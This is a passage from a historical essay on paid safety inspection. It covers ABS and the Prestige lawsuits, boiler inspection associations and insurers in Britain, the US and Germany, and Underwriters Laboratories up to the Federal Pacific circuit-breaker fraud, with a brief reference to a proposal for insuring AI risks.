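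An ABS subsidiary sold SafeHull, a computer analysis that predicted where a ship's structure was likely to corrode or crack. The Prestige's owners never bought it. In 1996 and 1998, the subsidiary analysed two tankers built to essentially the same plans as the Prestige, but ABS did not pass on the results to the surveyors who examined the Prestige.

Two earlier accidents had also led ABS to look for weaknesses in its surveys. In February 2000, after the Erika sank, it proposed that the leading societies tighten their rules immediately, partly by requiring this kind of analysis in every five-yearly survey. The societies had not agreed by the time of the Guangzhou survey, and ABS did not adopt any of the proposals on its own. It also announced a review of the records of 900 ships over twenty years old, but never meaningfully carried it out.

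In December 2000 the Castor, another tanker classed by ABS, suffered a major structural failure. An ABS report in October 2001 concluded that surveyors should carefully inspect the ballast tanks of certain older tankers every year. This change had not taken effect by the time of the Prestige's last annual survey.

Livingston does not explain why ABS waited for its competitors. Commercial pressure is a plausible reason, since owners might have left if ABS alone had demanded the analysis. ABS may also have believed that common rules would make more ships safer than a change affecting only the ships it classed. In either case, ABS knew of possible improvements to its surveys and was slow to make them.

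### Two courts

Spain sued ABS in New York in May 2003. It sought more than $1 billion in compensation, plus punitive damages (Swain 2010, *Reino De Espana v. Bureau of Shipping, et al*). *ABS Not Responsible for the Prestige Disaster* (Conflict of Laws) compares Spain's choice of court with France's strategy in the case of an earlier tanker, the Amoco Cadiz.

The case went through several stages:

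- In January 2008 the trial court dismissed the claim because an international convention on oil pollution allowed Spain to sue ABS only in Spanish courts. IOPC Funds, the intergovernmental bodies that compensate victims of tanker spills, report that the court treated ABS as one of the parties performing services for the ship.
- In 2009 an appeals court set this decision aside.
- In 2010 Swain dismissed the claim again, this time because ABS owed Spain no duty of care in these circumstances.
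- In 2012 the appeals court upheld the dismissal for a different reason. Livingston assumed that a duty existed but found too little evidence that ABS had been reckless to justify a trial.

Spain had conceded that negligence alone would not make a classification society liable. It alleged that the Prestige's master had sent ABS a fax in August 2002 warning of grave problems and that ABS had ignored it, which ABS disputed. Block (2012), in *Legal Lookout*, a law firm's commentary on the case, says that this evidence could show negligence at most, and advises businesses without a direct relationship with a society not to expect to recover money from it.

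The French courts reached the opposite result in the Erika case. In January 2008 a criminal court in Paris convicted RINA of causing pollution and fined it €375,000. It also ordered RINA, the oil company Total and the ship's owner and manager to jointly pay €192 million in damages. France's highest court upheld RINA's liability in 2012, a month after Spain lost its appeal in New York.

Under the New York outcome, a society that passes a doubtful ship may lose little beyond legal costs and reputation if the ship sinks, unless a claimant can prove recklessness. In Paris, RINA faced damages more than 500 times its fine, though it shared them with a far richer company. Even after these cases, a society's position differs considerably from an insurer's, because a society pays only if someone sues it and wins, which may take a decade.

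The rule in New York may also discourage societies from investigating their own weaknesses. Spain's case against ABS drew on the society's proposals after the Erika, its unfinished review and its SafeHull results. Spain lost, but a cautious lawyer might still advise a society to put less in writing.

### Rules after the sinkings

The European Commission can now fine a classification society without waiting for a coastal state to sue. Regulation 391/2009 lays down common rules for the societies that the EU recognises, and IACS's *Case COMP/39416 Ship Classification*, a set of commitments to the Commission, refers to it. The fine can be up to 5% of a society's average annual turnover from the work the regulation covers, and the Commission can also withdraw recognition.

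A companion law, Directive 2009/15, lets a flag state recover money from a society whose fault has made the state liable for an accident. For ordinary negligence, the state may cap the society's payment, but at no less than €4 million for deaths and injuries and €2 million for property damage. The minimum for property damage is about 1% of the damages in the Erika case.

IACS also limited competition over how strongly ships are built. Its members can usually opt out of part of a common requirement if they give technical reasons, but this does not apply to the Common Structural Rules, which set minimum standards for the hulls of oil tankers and bulk carriers contracted for construction since April 2006. This removes one reason for an owner to shop around, but two societies can still apply the same rule with different rigour. A panel report published by EMSA, the EU's maritime safety agency,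 listed variations in the content of classification surveys among its main concerns about tankers.

Classification societies can be compared by how often port inspectors find faults in the ships they have passed. The trade site Maritime Page discusses one such performance table, in which four current members of IACS (the Polish, Croatian and Indian registers and Türk Loydu) rank only as "medium". The Russian Maritime Register of Shipping, which IACS expelled in 2022, still scores well. IACS membership is therefore an imperfect guide to a society's record. The Erika's eight port inspections are a reason to treat such tables with caution too, since inspectors who do not enter a ship's tanks cannot count the faults inside them.

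Sanctions have given some tanker owners a different reason to change society. By October 2025 the European Union had listed 557 ships, mostly tankers carrying Russian oil, and barred them from its ports and from many maritime services. A European society that stops serving such a ship may be doing so to obey the law, regardless of the ship's condition. The owner then needs another society, and one outside IACS is not bound by its transfer procedure. As Maritime Page points out, a society can keep a flag state's authorisation after losing its IACS membership. A tanker can therefore have valid certificates even if the society most familiar with it no longer inspects it.

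## Steam boilers: inspection associations and insurers

Nineteenth-century boiler inspectors came much closer to sharing the loss from an accident than classification societies, which usually lose little money when a ship they have passed sinks. This was because many boiler owners wanted inspection and insurance from the same firm. The first inspection body, in Manchester, sold only inspection. Insurers soon competed with it, and some rarely examined the boilers they covered. In 1866 an American company set out to insure boilers and inspect them properly under one contract.

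### How boilers explode

A boiler is a closed metal vessel in which a fire turns water into steam. Pressure lets the water get much hotter than its normal boiling point. If the shell tears, the pressure falls, some of the water flashes into steam, and the steam rips the tear wider. Marten, chief engineer of an inspection and insurance company in the English Midlands, compared this to gunpowder, which burns slowly enough to keep pushing a projectile until it leaves the gun. He estimated that each cubic foot of water in a boiler working at 60 pounds of pressure had the explosive effect of a pound of gunpowder. Both comparisons appear in his book *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions*, which reprints papers he gave to fellow engineers in 1866 and 1870.

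Two boilers exploded together at Aberaman in Wales in 1864, after corrosive water had eaten into their plates for about eight years. People had watched the damage spread and thought it harmless. Other boilers burst from overpressure, often because someone had tampered with the safety valve, which is meant to release steam before the pressure gets too high. In one case someone fastened three bricks to the valve's lever and lit the fires early, hoping to have plenty of steam by morning. Low water is dangerous because it uncovers the metal above the fire, which then overheats and softens. Scale, a crust of minerals left by the water, can also cause overheating by keeping water away from the metal.

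Marten sorted the 219 explosions recorded in Britain in the four years to June 1870 by cause:

| Cause | Explosions |
|---|---|
| Worn, corroded or burnt plates | 89 |
| Bad construction, defective fittings or lack of repair | 69 |
| Low water, scale, mud or badly placed flues | 28 |
| Excess pressure | 25 |
| Other or uncertain | 8 |

Investigators of the time often blamed low water, which usually meant blaming the attendant. In 1854 a boiler about a month old exploded at a works in Hartford, Connecticut, and killed sixteen people. According to *Fales & Gray Explosion Underscores Need for a Hartford Hospital*, the inquiry pointed to carelessness by the boiler's engineer, who had died in the blast, but also faulted the company. Marten thought many attendants had been condemned almost without a hearing.

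An inspector standing beside a working boiler could check the gauges and safety valve and look for visible leaks. To find pits, grooves or scale inside, the inspector had to climb in once the boiler was cold and empty. The inspector also had to crawl through the flues, the brick passages that carried hot gas around the outside, and some were too narrow to enter unless workmen pulled down the brickwork. The alternative was to fill the boiler with water and pump it above its working pressure. Marten considered this a good test of a new boiler's workmanship, but he knew of old boilers that had withstood double their working pressure while dangerously corroded.

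An inspector could not safely take an attendant's word for what was inside a boiler. Scientific American's *The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company* (1871) quotes an inspector who found sediment eight inches deep, so hard that it took a hammer and chisel to remove. The engineer in charge had said he cleaned the boilers three days earlier, and had objected to another examination.

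### How many explosions there were

Boiler explosions in Britain killed 617 people and injured 997 between 1864 and 1874, according to the Science Museum Group's *Manchester Steam Users Association*. It gives no source, but the figures are roughly in line with a parliamentary committee's. The committee's totals, reproduced in Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, rose from 104 explosions and 209 deaths in the 1840s to 483 explosions and 710 deaths in the 1860s. Part of the rise came from better records and a growing number of boilers, but between about 1840 and 1869, deaths rose faster than the horsepower of Britain's stationary steam engines.

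Campaigners could make these numbers look large or small by comparing them with railway deaths. The Manchester inspection association told the Home Secretary that boiler explosions had killed 390 people between 1863 and 1868, while 244 railway passengers had died. Marten, who opposed government inspection, wrote that railway accidents killed more than three times as many people as boilers did. Both statements may be true, since the association counted only passengers and Marten probably included railway workers and others.

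Hartford Steam Boiler, the American insurer now called HSB, says in its company history that boilers exploded in the 1850s at a rate of "almost one every four days". It cites no source, so this claim is harder to check. That rate would mean about 900 explosions in the decade. The British records show 248 in those years, or one every fifteen days, and Marten's admittedly incomplete list has only 327 explosions outside Britain from 1800 to the middle of 1866.

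Hugh Mason, an MP, used a similar phrase in the House of Commons in 1882, when he said that there was about one explosion a week, with one death and two injuries every four days. Someone may later have confused the deaths with the explosions, but there is no evidence of that, and the American claim cannot be traced to any count. The rate itself is not absurd. Hartford's records for 1880, quoted in Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* (1881), list 170 explosions and 259 deaths in the United States. That is about one explosion every two days, though presumably among many more boilers than in the 1850s.

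### Manchester: inspection without insurance

William Fairbairn, a Manchester engineer, often gave evidence at inquests into boiler explosions. According to Grace's Guide, he traced an explosion that killed seven people at Blackburn in 1853 to the boiler's defective condition. He wanted boiler owners to employ inspectors jointly, and his association was formally established in January 1855. It had invited 635 owners, and 271 joined. It later became the Manchester Steam Users' Association.

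Fairbairn hoped to make steam safer and to remove "any pretence for Government inspection". Lancashire manufacturers already disliked the government's factory inspectors, but Bartrip doubts that boiler legislation was close.

Members had to be within 35 miles of Manchester. They paid £2 to join and 30 shillings (£1.50) a year for each boiler. After each visit the inspector wrote a report, sent one copy to the owner and filed the other. The owner could ignore the report, and the association lost no money if the boiler then exploded.

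Boiler owners paid for their own inspections, but the pressure on inspectors to be lenient was probably weaker than in ship classification. A shipowner can profit from an undeserved class certificate, but a Manchester mill owner had nobody to show his report to. He was paying 30 shillings for advice about his own boiler, and a false pass would have wasted his money. The scheme's weakness was that membership was voluntary, and Fairbairn later admitted that only a fraction of Manchester's boiler users had joined.

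Some boiler owners stayed away because the association offered no insurance. Its committee had refused on principle, making the moral hazard argument that insurance would encourage carelessness, which it thought "should be punished rather than rewarded". The Steam Boiler Assurance Company opened in Manchester in 1859 and sold insurance together with inspection. Robert Longridge, the association's first chief inspector, had left in 1858, according to Grace's Guide's *Manchester Steam Users Association*, and by 1871 he was writing a boiler insurer's annual reports.

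In 1864 the association gave way and accepted financial liability if a boiler it had inspected exploded. It called this a guarantee, but Bartrip considers it effectively insurance.

### Insurers who seldom looked inside

The new competitors had a reason to inspect that the association had lacked, but it was often weak. Bartrip reports that steam users frequently insured their boilers for a nominal sum, perhaps £100, to get a cheap inspection. With so little at risk, the insurer sometimes thought the visit wasn't worth making.

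The insurer's condition from the start of the report, that an inspection must cost less than the claims it prevents, shows why. Witnesses before the parliamentary committee estimated that Britain had 100,000 to 200,000 boilers, and Marten's records imply about 55 explosions a year. Even at the lower estimate, the average boiler had about a 1 in 1,800 chance of exploding each year. An insurer with £100 at stake on each boiler could therefore expect to pay about one shilling per boiler a year in claims. If a thorough inspection cost close to the 30 shillings the association charged, the insurer would lose money on it even if inspection prevented every explosion.

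To break even at that price, the insurer would have needed about £2,700 at stake on each boiler. An explosion at Batley shortly before 1881 killed sixteen people and did £3,000 of damage, so even full cover for a disaster like that would barely have justified the expense. The calculation is rough because Marten's total includes ships and locomotives, and his records missed some explosions. An insurer could also gain by examining a boiler once, before the policy began, to avoid insuring one in bad condition.

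Boiler owners and insurers hardly took deaths into account, because deaths rarely cost them much. For much of the nineteenth century, an injured worker could win damages only by proving that the employer had been personally negligent, and few workers could afford to sue. Public policy also discouraged insurance against harm to outsiders. A boiler-maker told the committee in 1871 that "nobody seems to suffer very much except those who are hurt by the explosion".

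On the morning of 9 October 1879, a boiler exploded at the Balme & Pritchard cloth-finishing works in Halifax, Yorkshire. It flew 34 yards through the works and hit a neighbouring row of cottages. Six people died, including John Pritchard, one of the firm's partners, who had been standing nearby.

*Steam Boilers* (1880), an article in New Zealand's Inangahua Times, summarises a monthly report in which the Manchester association's chief engineer made an example of the case. He said that the boiler had been insured since its installation in 1871 but had gone more than four years without an internal examination. He described it as badly built and tearing itself apart a little every day, but said the owners had received no warning and thought it perfectly safe. He argued that insurers existed to make a profit, and that competent inspections cost them more than letting boilers burst and paying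 compensation.

He was attacking a competitor, and Calderdale Companion's *Explosion at Balme & Pritchard Limited [1879]*, a local history page, says that the firm's boilers had been examined a week before the explosion. It does not say whether anyone went inside. The two accounts are compatible if that examination was only external, as was common. Henry Hiller of the National Boiler Insurance Company told the committee that most clients were reluctant to stop production for an examination. His company then had to drop the policy or settle for an external inspection.

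An internal inspection might well have made a difference at Halifax. Iron's *The Halifax Boiler Explosion* (1879) describes an internal flue made of two tubes that joined in a U-shaped section near the front. The design was awkward, and nobody could have seen the condition of the joint from outside the boiler.

Less than two weeks after the explosion, the Bradford Observer proposed that an insurer who had neglected inspection should pay for the actual damage, even if the policy covered less. This would have increased the insurer's financial risk without requiring government inspectors. It would not have settled how to prove neglect, which depends on what counts as an adequate examination.

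### Hartford: inspection paid for by the premium

Several young businessmen in Hartford formed the Polytechnic Club in 1857 to discuss the science of everyday life, and they often talked about boilers. They reasoned that insurance could give boiler owners a reason to accept inspection and would also guarantee its quality, since the company would pay for what its inspectors missed. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company received its charter on 30 June 1866 and opened for business the following February.

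Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, a paper written for American actuaries around 1916, describes the first prices. The company charged 1% to 1.5% of the sum insured each year, depending mainly on steam pressure, with a minimum of $30. A plant with two boilers at 80 pounds of pressure might take $750 of cover on each boiler and $2,500 on its machinery and buildings, a total of $4,000, for a premium of $40. The minimum prevented owners from buying a nearly worthless policy just to get a cheap inspection, as owners did in England.

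By the time Fitch wrote, thirteen American companies sold boiler insurance, and they spent about half of their premium income on inspection. The other half had to cover claims, agents' commissions and administration, so unless the companies were losing money, they must have spent much less on claims than on inspection.

These proportions also gave insurers a strong incentive to skimp on inspection. A company that stopped inspecting would save about 50 cents of every premium dollar. Since claims took less than 50 cents, the company would make more money unless claims more than doubled. Fitch thought that cutting inspection would cause a large proportional rise in losses, and he also mentioned the insurers' moral responsibility. His argument is plausible, but he was defending a large expense to an audience that set insurance prices. A company might also keep inspecting because customers would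 notice if the engineer stopped coming.

Insurers also had more money at stake. They had once considered cover of about $5,000 per boiler sufficient, but by 1916 a single policy could cover several hundred thousand dollars. Such policies included the owner's liability for deaths and injuries, which new compensation laws were making more expensive. The insurer's loss from an explosion was now much closer to the harm it caused, although insurers increasingly reinsured part of the larger risks with other insurers.

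Fitch, citing Hartford's magazine The Locomotive, reports that inspectors found 1,685,920 defects from 1906 to 1915 and classed 184,240 of them, about 11%, as dangerous. In 1915 alone they recorded 17,843 cases of internal corrosion. The figures show that inspectors were looking inside boilers and finding faults, but not how many of those boilers would otherwise have exploded, because owners or their own engineers would have caught some of the faults. The inspectors also decided which defects to call dangerous.

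Inspectors had a personal interest in boiler safety. American Machinist reported that Patrick Shields, a Hartford inspector, was killed when a boiler only four years old exploded at an elevator factory in Rochester, New York. He had been in the boiler room for no more than five minutes.

### Germany: owners' associations with official standing

In 1865 a boiler exploded at a brewery in Mannheim, and early the next year a group of boiler owners there founded an association to employ its own inspecting engineers. Owners in other German cities did the same. The idea resembled Fairbairn's, but inspection was voluntary in Manchester, whereas several German states already required officials to inspect boilers. From the early 1870s Prussia exempted boilers from state inspection if an approved association inspected them, so owners had to choose between the association's engineer and the state's.

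This gave the associations customers and authority. They later took on lifts, vehicles and electrical installations, and became the Technische Überwachungsvereine (technical inspection associations), better known as TÜV. The modern TÜV bodies inspect and certify for fees in many countries. TÜV SÜD, which grew out of the Mannheim association, certified the stability of dams in Brazil.

### Were inspected boilers safer?

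The most direct comparison comes from the Manchester association, which announced in 1896 that it had recorded 44 explosions in the past year. It said that only one was in a member's boiler, and that this one happened in "peculiar circumstances". Grace's Guide takes this from a report in The Times.

The figure of one explosion in 44 is a count, not a rate, so judging whether members' boilers were safer requires knowing how many they owned. If Britain had 150,000 boilers, for example, members' boilers were safer than everyone else's only if members owned more than about 3,400 of them, or one in 44. A single year is also weak evidence, because a second explosion would have doubled the members' total.

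Even a true difference in explosion rates could come from selection. For example, careful owners' boilers might have a 1 in 5,000 chance of exploding each year, and careless owners' boilers a 1 in 1,000 chance. If only careful owners joined, members' boilers would explode one fifth as often as the others even if inspection prevented nothing.

There is some evidence that this happened. The 1870 committee heard a suggestion that the firms paying for inspection were safety-conscious and kept their boilers in good order anyway. Insurers also pushed bad boilers out of the inspected group. Charles Thompson, chairman of the National Boiler Insurance Company, told the committee that his company could do no more about a defective boiler than refuse to renew its policy, and that some of these boilers stayed in use, occasionally with disastrous results. If one exploded, it would have counted as an uninspected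 boiler, even though an inspector had correctly condemned it. Cheap policies may have had the opposite effect by attracting owners who already expected trouble.

National figures do not settle the question either. Bartrip found that deaths fell from about 1870 while boiler use rose sharply. But Hiller estimated that independent inspectors covered fewer than 20,000 boilers in 1870, less than a fifth of even the lowest estimate of the total. If those boilers were as risky as the rest, inspecting them perfectly could have cut explosions by no more than a fifth. Bartrip lists other possible causes of the fall, including stronger steel, better riveting, better medical care and an 1880 law that made it easier for workers to claim damages. He thinks private inspectors had good safety records but never brought explosions under control, because owners did not have to use them.

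Marten's work on individual explosions is more persuasive. He judged that 62 of the 219 recent British explosions came from faults that only periodic examination could detect. Examination would also have caught nearly all the faults behind the others, he thought, except those with extraneous or unknown causes. He worked for an inspection company, so "nearly all" is probably an overestimate. But corrosion thins a boiler plate over years, and an inspector who gets inside can measure it and ask for a repair. Inspection very likely prevented some explosions, but these figures are not enough to work out how many.

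### From private inspection to law

Britain's private inspection bodies opposed compulsory inspection for decades. In 1869 three MPs introduced a bill under which the Board of Trade would have registered and inspected boilers. The Manchester association sent the Home Office counter-proposals, directors of an insurance company travelled to London to lobby MPs, and the sponsors withdrew the bill without a debate. John Hick, who chaired the parliamentary committee that followed, also sat on the association's committee. The parliamentary committee rejected compulsory inspection in 1871, partly because it feared that owners would feel less responsible for safety. It recommended instead that the owner of an exploded boiler should have to prove that the cause was beyond his control.

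Marten made a similar argument about responsibility. His concern is reasonable, but the inspection bodies also stood to gain from the committee's approach. Owners facing more liability would have bought more inspection and insurance, and the government would not have competed for the work.

Trade unions wanted the law to require certificates of competence for boiler attendants. They said employers opposed this for fear of higher wages, and insurers for fear of selling fewer policies. The association meanwhile drafted a milder bill, according to the Science Museum Group, and Mason, by then the association's president, sponsored it in Parliament. The Boiler Explosions Act of 1882 required owners to report explosions and let the Board of Trade investigate them. It did not make boiler inspection compulsory. An Act of 1890 extended these rules to ships, mines and homes. Bills for compulsory inspection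 failed, largely because the private bodies opposed them.

In the Factory and Workshop Act of 1901, Parliament finally required a competent person to examine every factory steam boiler at least once every fourteen months. An insurer's engineer could do this work, so the insurers kept their inspection business and gained customers who could no longer refuse inspection. In 1932 the Manchester association became part of an insurance company.

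A boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, in 1905 did much to bring about boiler legislation in the United States. The explosion and the fire that followed killed 58 people, injured more than 100 and destroyed property worth about $250,000. Massachusetts set up a board to write boiler rules in 1907. Manufacturers then faced the prospect of different rules in every state, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers drafted a common code, first published in 1915. The code told manufacturers how to design and build boilers, and states could adopt it as law. Hartford had already issued its own specifications, which the company says quickly became the accepted ones for design, manufacture and maintenance.

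Railway locomotives, by contrast, were mostly uninsured, and their explosions caused heavy losses. A few years before Fitch wrote, the federal government began to regulate their design, construction and inspection, and he noticed fewer explosions in the next year or two. This suggests that government rules could help where insurers had no stake, although a year or two of figures is weak evidence.

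Today most American states require periodic inspection of many kinds of boiler and accept reports from insurers' inspectors who hold a state commission. The inspector works for the company that would pay for an explosion but reports to an authority that can refuse or withdraw permission to operate. This arrangement combines insurer-backed inspection with delegated certification. It also closes the gap Thompson described in 1870, because an owner whose insurer condemns a boiler cannot legally keep running it by dropping the policy.

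Hartford still does this work, and has belonged to the German reinsurer Munich Re since 2009. The Connecticut Insurance Department's *Order Adopting Report of Examination* (2024) describes its main business as equipment breakdown insurance combined with a high level of inspection to prevent losses. It also takes on equipment and other specialist risks from more than 390 insurers. Hartford also sells inspections without necessarily insuring the equipment. When it doesn't insure the equipment, its engineers may look for the same cracks and corrosion, but the company won't have to pay an insurance claim if they miss them.

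## Electrical goods: Underwriters Laboratories

In the 1890s, fire insurers who worried about electricity backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose mark now appears on billions of products. Boiler insurers had to send an engineer to every boiler they covered, but a laboratory could test a few light switches to learn about the thousands made to the same design. By 1917 the insurers had stopped funding the laboratory, and manufacturers were paying to have their own goods tested.

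### The Chicago fair

New England mill owners had earlier given insurers a reason to prevent fires by becoming the insurers themselves. Zachariah Allen made his Rhode Island mill safer, but his insurer would not lower his premium, so in 1835 he founded a company in which mill owners insured one another. Members of such "factory mutuals" shared the cost of every fire, so they had good reason to accept inspections and keep careless owners out. This suited a small group of large, similar buildings, but the owners of a city's shops and houses were too numerous to inspect one another.

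Investor-owned companies insured many of those buildings, and in 1893 they faced electricity on a huge scale at the World's Columbian Exposition in Chicago. Its builders had run miles of untried wiring close to walls of jute and plaster. According to *Engineering Progress* (2016), the authorised history of Underwriters Laboratories, insurers considered refusing to cover the fairgrounds. Two Chicago insurers' associations brought in William Merrill, a young electrical inspector for fire insurers in Boston. He followed the fire patrols around the site and examined the wiring and exhibits. The insurers went ahead with the policies, at least partly because of his inspections.

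Merrill had already suggested to his Boston employers that someone should test electrical equipment before it went on sale, but they had turned him down. In Chicago he won the support of insurers and some equipment manufacturers. In 1894 he opened the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau above a fire patrol station, in a room also used as a hayloft.

Merrill's first report dealt with an asbestos paper whose maker claimed it would neither burn nor absorb water. He found that it was fireproof but did absorb water, which made it unsuitable as electrical insulation. He was right on both points, but his tests did not cover what asbestos does to the lungs. The laboratory's later work helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools.

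In 1895 the bureau completed 75 tests on a budget of $3,000, or $40 a test. For a switch installed in 4,000 buildings, that would come to one cent per building, far less than the cost of sending an inspector to each. If one insurer had paid for a test, its competitors would have benefited too, which is probably why the insurers shared the cost. Merrill's laboratory published its first list of approved fittings in 1898. Eighteenth-century underwriters had fined members who showed their ship register to outsiders, but the laboratory's list was more useful the more builders read it.

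Insurers also led the founding of the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, at first to agree on common rules for sprinklers. The association later took over the National Electrical Code, which sets out how to wire a building safely. Many states and cities have adopted the code as law. The association does not test or approve products. Under a 1914 agreement, UL alone judged whether a device was technically suitable.

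### How a product earns the mark

UL writes a standard for each type of product, setting out the tests the product must pass. In the 1910s a manufacturer applied by sending a description of the product, and UL replied with the number of samples it wanted. Engineers then tried to make the samples fail. Testing averaged about a month in 1916, and about half of the products passed. The manufacturer paid whether or not the product passed. A council of outside experts, many of them insurance underwriters, reviewed the findings. UL then added successful products to its published list, and those enrolled in its label service could carry the UL label.

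Electric irons became popular after 1912, but early models often started fires while switched on. According to Wernick's *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc.*, UL did not list one until 1926, when a model with automatic temperature control passed. Popular Electronics' *Behind the U.L. Label* (1955) describes a later version of the test. Engineers ran an iron continuously for 500 hours, or about three weeks, and dropped it four times during the run. They also measured the temperature of its parts and checked that the thermostat worked. The drops mattered because people knock irons off ironing boards, and an iron with a broken thermostat may keep getting hotter. UL tested for safety, so a listing did not mean that an iron pressed clothes well.

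A manufacturer could pass this test and then fit a cheaper thermostat in the irons it sold. To guard against this, UL began regular factory inspections in 1905, starting with fire extinguishers, and set up its label service the following year. UL wrote a handbook for each product, which the inspector and the manufacturer both used. The inspector checked the first batch against a list and then came back regularly. Today these visits are usually unannounced. UL also retested listed appliances at least once a year. It tested every length of fire hose, but testing every iron was impractical because the test took three weeks and wore out the iron.

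The laboratory could not order a manufacturer to change a product, but a bad report could persuade one to do so. Merrill recalled that after he criticised some of the standard sprinklers of the day, their manufacturers came to see him and began making improvements. UL can also withdraw a listing, but this does not affect products already in people's homes, such as irons.

### From insurers' money to manufacturers' fees

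Underwriters Laboratories dates its financial split from the National Board of Fire Underwriters, the insurers' national body, to 1917, though Wernick's chronology implies 1916. By then, manufacturers had probably been paying most of UL's costs for years. UL's 1901 charter already provided for contracts with them, and Wernick reports that its budget was $300,000 by 1905. In letters exchanged with the National Board, Merrill put the insurers' contribution at $250,000, apparently meaning the total over many years. If both figures are right, that total was less than UL's budget for a single year at the 1905 level. Merrill also complained about press notices suggesting that the Board made large annual contributions.

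The insurers had their own reason to distance themselves from UL. An official of the National Board wanted to keep the Board out of lawsuits over UL's work, including one about fire hose and another about acetylene equipment.

But the insurers kept a say in how UL was run. Insurance underwriters continued to sit on the councils that reviewed test results, and from 1921 to 1938 a manager at the Hartford Fire Insurance Company chaired UL's board. So for at least two decades after the split, manufacturers paid for the tests, and people from the insurance industry, which covered fire losses, helped oversee them. Lloyd's Register had a similar arrangement in the nineteenth century.

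UL reincorporated as a non-profit in 1936. It had already tested products other than electrical goods, including safes and aircraft, and soon tested many more. In 2012 it moved its testing and certification work into a for-profit company, now called UL Solutions, which listed its shares on the New York Stock Exchange in April 2024. A separate non-profit, UL Standards & Engagement, writes the standards that define the tests. It sold the shares in the 2024 offering and remained the controlling shareholder, so it benefits when the testing business does well.

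### Do buyers keep the testing honest?

UL's defenders point out that its mark has stayed credible for a century even though manufacturers pay for it. In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2026) accepts that the arrangement works, and argues that it does so because the people who buy electrical goods are usually the people a faulty product would hurt. They want safe products, so manufacturers pay for rigorous tests to satisfy them. Weil does not expect this to work for AI, where much of the harm would fall on people other than the buyers, and he proposes compulsory insurance instead.

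He also says that UL earned its authority in the decades when it answered to underwriters. This is partly true, especially since the underwriters' influence outlasted their funding. But UL issued about 50 million labels a year in 1915 and 50 million a month by 1923, so much of its early growth came around or after the financial split.

The electric iron does not fit Weil's explanation well. For about fourteen years people bought irons that often caused fires, and none had a UL listing. Many buyers may not have known about the mark, or may have decided that an iron was worth the risk. Either way, their own exposure to fire did not make them insist on a tested product.

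A builder or electrician often chooses a home's circuit breakers, but the family that moves in later bears the risk. This distinction decided a legal dispute over aluminium house wiring in 1982, which the engineer Jesse Aronstein describes in a report reprinted in the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Log of Meeting* (2008). The commission, the federal agency that investigates dangerous consumer goods, wanted to act against the wiring. The courts held that it had no authority unless a substantial share of new-home buyers hired the electrician directly, which they generally do not.

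Much of the pressure to obtain UL's label comes from building inspectors rather than buyers. Business Week reported in 1980 that a product usually needed the label to meet local electrical codes. Aronstein writes that an inspector would not have accepted the installation without it. Many large retailers also refuse to stock electrical goods that no recognised laboratory has listed, partly because they could be sued after a fire. Their customers' wishes probably matter too, and Weil's explanation is more convincing for a toaster or a heater, which the buyer takes home and uses.

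These demands give UL some protection from its clients. A manufacturer that dislikes a result cannot simply sell the product without a label, although it may be able to try another laboratory. UL's clients pay its fees, but it has so many of them that losing one would cost it little, whereas being caught selling labels could drive many away.

The inspector on a building site, however, checks that a breaker has a label, not that it works. The more sales depend on the label, the more a manufacturer can gain by getting it dishonestly. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that federal officials had raided five firms for allegedly selling refurbished breakers as new under false brand names. Some of the breakers failed UL requirements. Even a power company, an expert buyer, had bought 30 of the suspect breakers for a nuclear plant, through an authorised distributor.

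### The Federal Pacific circuit breakers

A circuit breaker cuts the power when the current gets high enough to overheat the wires. In one of UL's tests, the breaker must switch off, or trip, within a set time at 135% of its rated current, which is 40.5 amps for a 30-amp breaker. A breaker that doesn't trip until 44 amps lets the wires run hotter than the electrician planned for, and one that jams gives no protection.

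Federal Pacific Electric, based in Newark, New Jersey, sold a cheap line of breakers called Stab-Lok. By 1980, according to Business Week, suspect Federal Pacific equipment might have been in 10% of the American homes built or renovated over the previous decade or more. UL had listed the breakers, but Federal Pacific's staff ran the tests at the company's premises while a UL inspector watched.

The problem surfaced after the safety commission raised concerns about fires and UL changed its test procedure for breakers. In the autumn of 1979 UL withdrew nearly 400 of Federal Pacific's labels. Reliance Electric, which Exxon bought the same year, had paid $345 million for Federal Pacific that March. In June 1980 Reliance sued to cancel the purchase or get its money back. Reliance Electric (1980) then announced that Federal Pacific appeared to have obtained the labels for most of its breakers "through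 improper practices", though it said that the breakers then in production met UL's requirements.

Reliance's allegation alone would be weak evidence, because the company needed to show deception to recover its money. But the allegation also damaged a business that Reliance still owned, and Reliance made the same allegation in a report to the US financial regulator. That report, which Friedman quotes in *FPE Fraud Stab-Lok® SEC Report*, said that the practices had gone on "for many years". In a class action by consumers, a New Jersey court later found that Federal Pacific had committed fraud by claiming that its breakers met UL's standard.

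Accounts of the method are less certain. A commission engineer who had worked for UL suggested to Business Week that Federal Pacific might have rigged its test equipment. Aronstein told News 4 (2012), a television news programme, that the company's representatives used a remote control to trip breakers that did not trip by themselves.

Honest tests would probably have exposed the fault quickly. In 1982, under a contract with the commission, Aronstein tested 122 two-pole breakers, the kind used for clothes dryers and other heavy appliances. When he overloaded one pole at a time, 62 failed to trip at 135% of their rated current. If half the breakers leaving the factory were that bad, a random sample of three would include at least one failure seven times out of eight (1 − 0.5³). New breakers may have done better, but over years of visits, honest tests should have revealed even a much lower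 failure rate. Testing more samples would not have helped while the manufacturer controlled the equipment.

UL's general counsel told Business Week that there was no evidence of a substantial hazard to users. He added that UL's dealings with its client were proprietary, so he could not publicly confirm that UL had withdrawn the labels. According to Aronstein, UL never published its own test results. This secrecy is a serious problem for Weil's argument, because buyers cannot punish a bad manufacturer or a careless laboratory if client confidentiality keeps the results from them.

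In August 1981 Maritime Reporter carried a notice warning building owners that some other Federal Pacific breakers needed replacing or modifying. Aronstein says the public never received a warning about the household breakers. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (1983) confirmed that the household breakers failed some of UL's tests, but it closed its investigation because it could not link the failures to a hazard. Determining whether there was a link would have cost several million dollars, and the commission's budget for the year was $34 million.

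Reliance, which was trying to undo its purchase because of the deception, told the commission that the breakers were safe. It said they would trip at most overloads unless someone had repeatedly switched them on and off in a way no household would. It argued that at the few levels where they might not trip, the current was too low to heat the wires dangerously.

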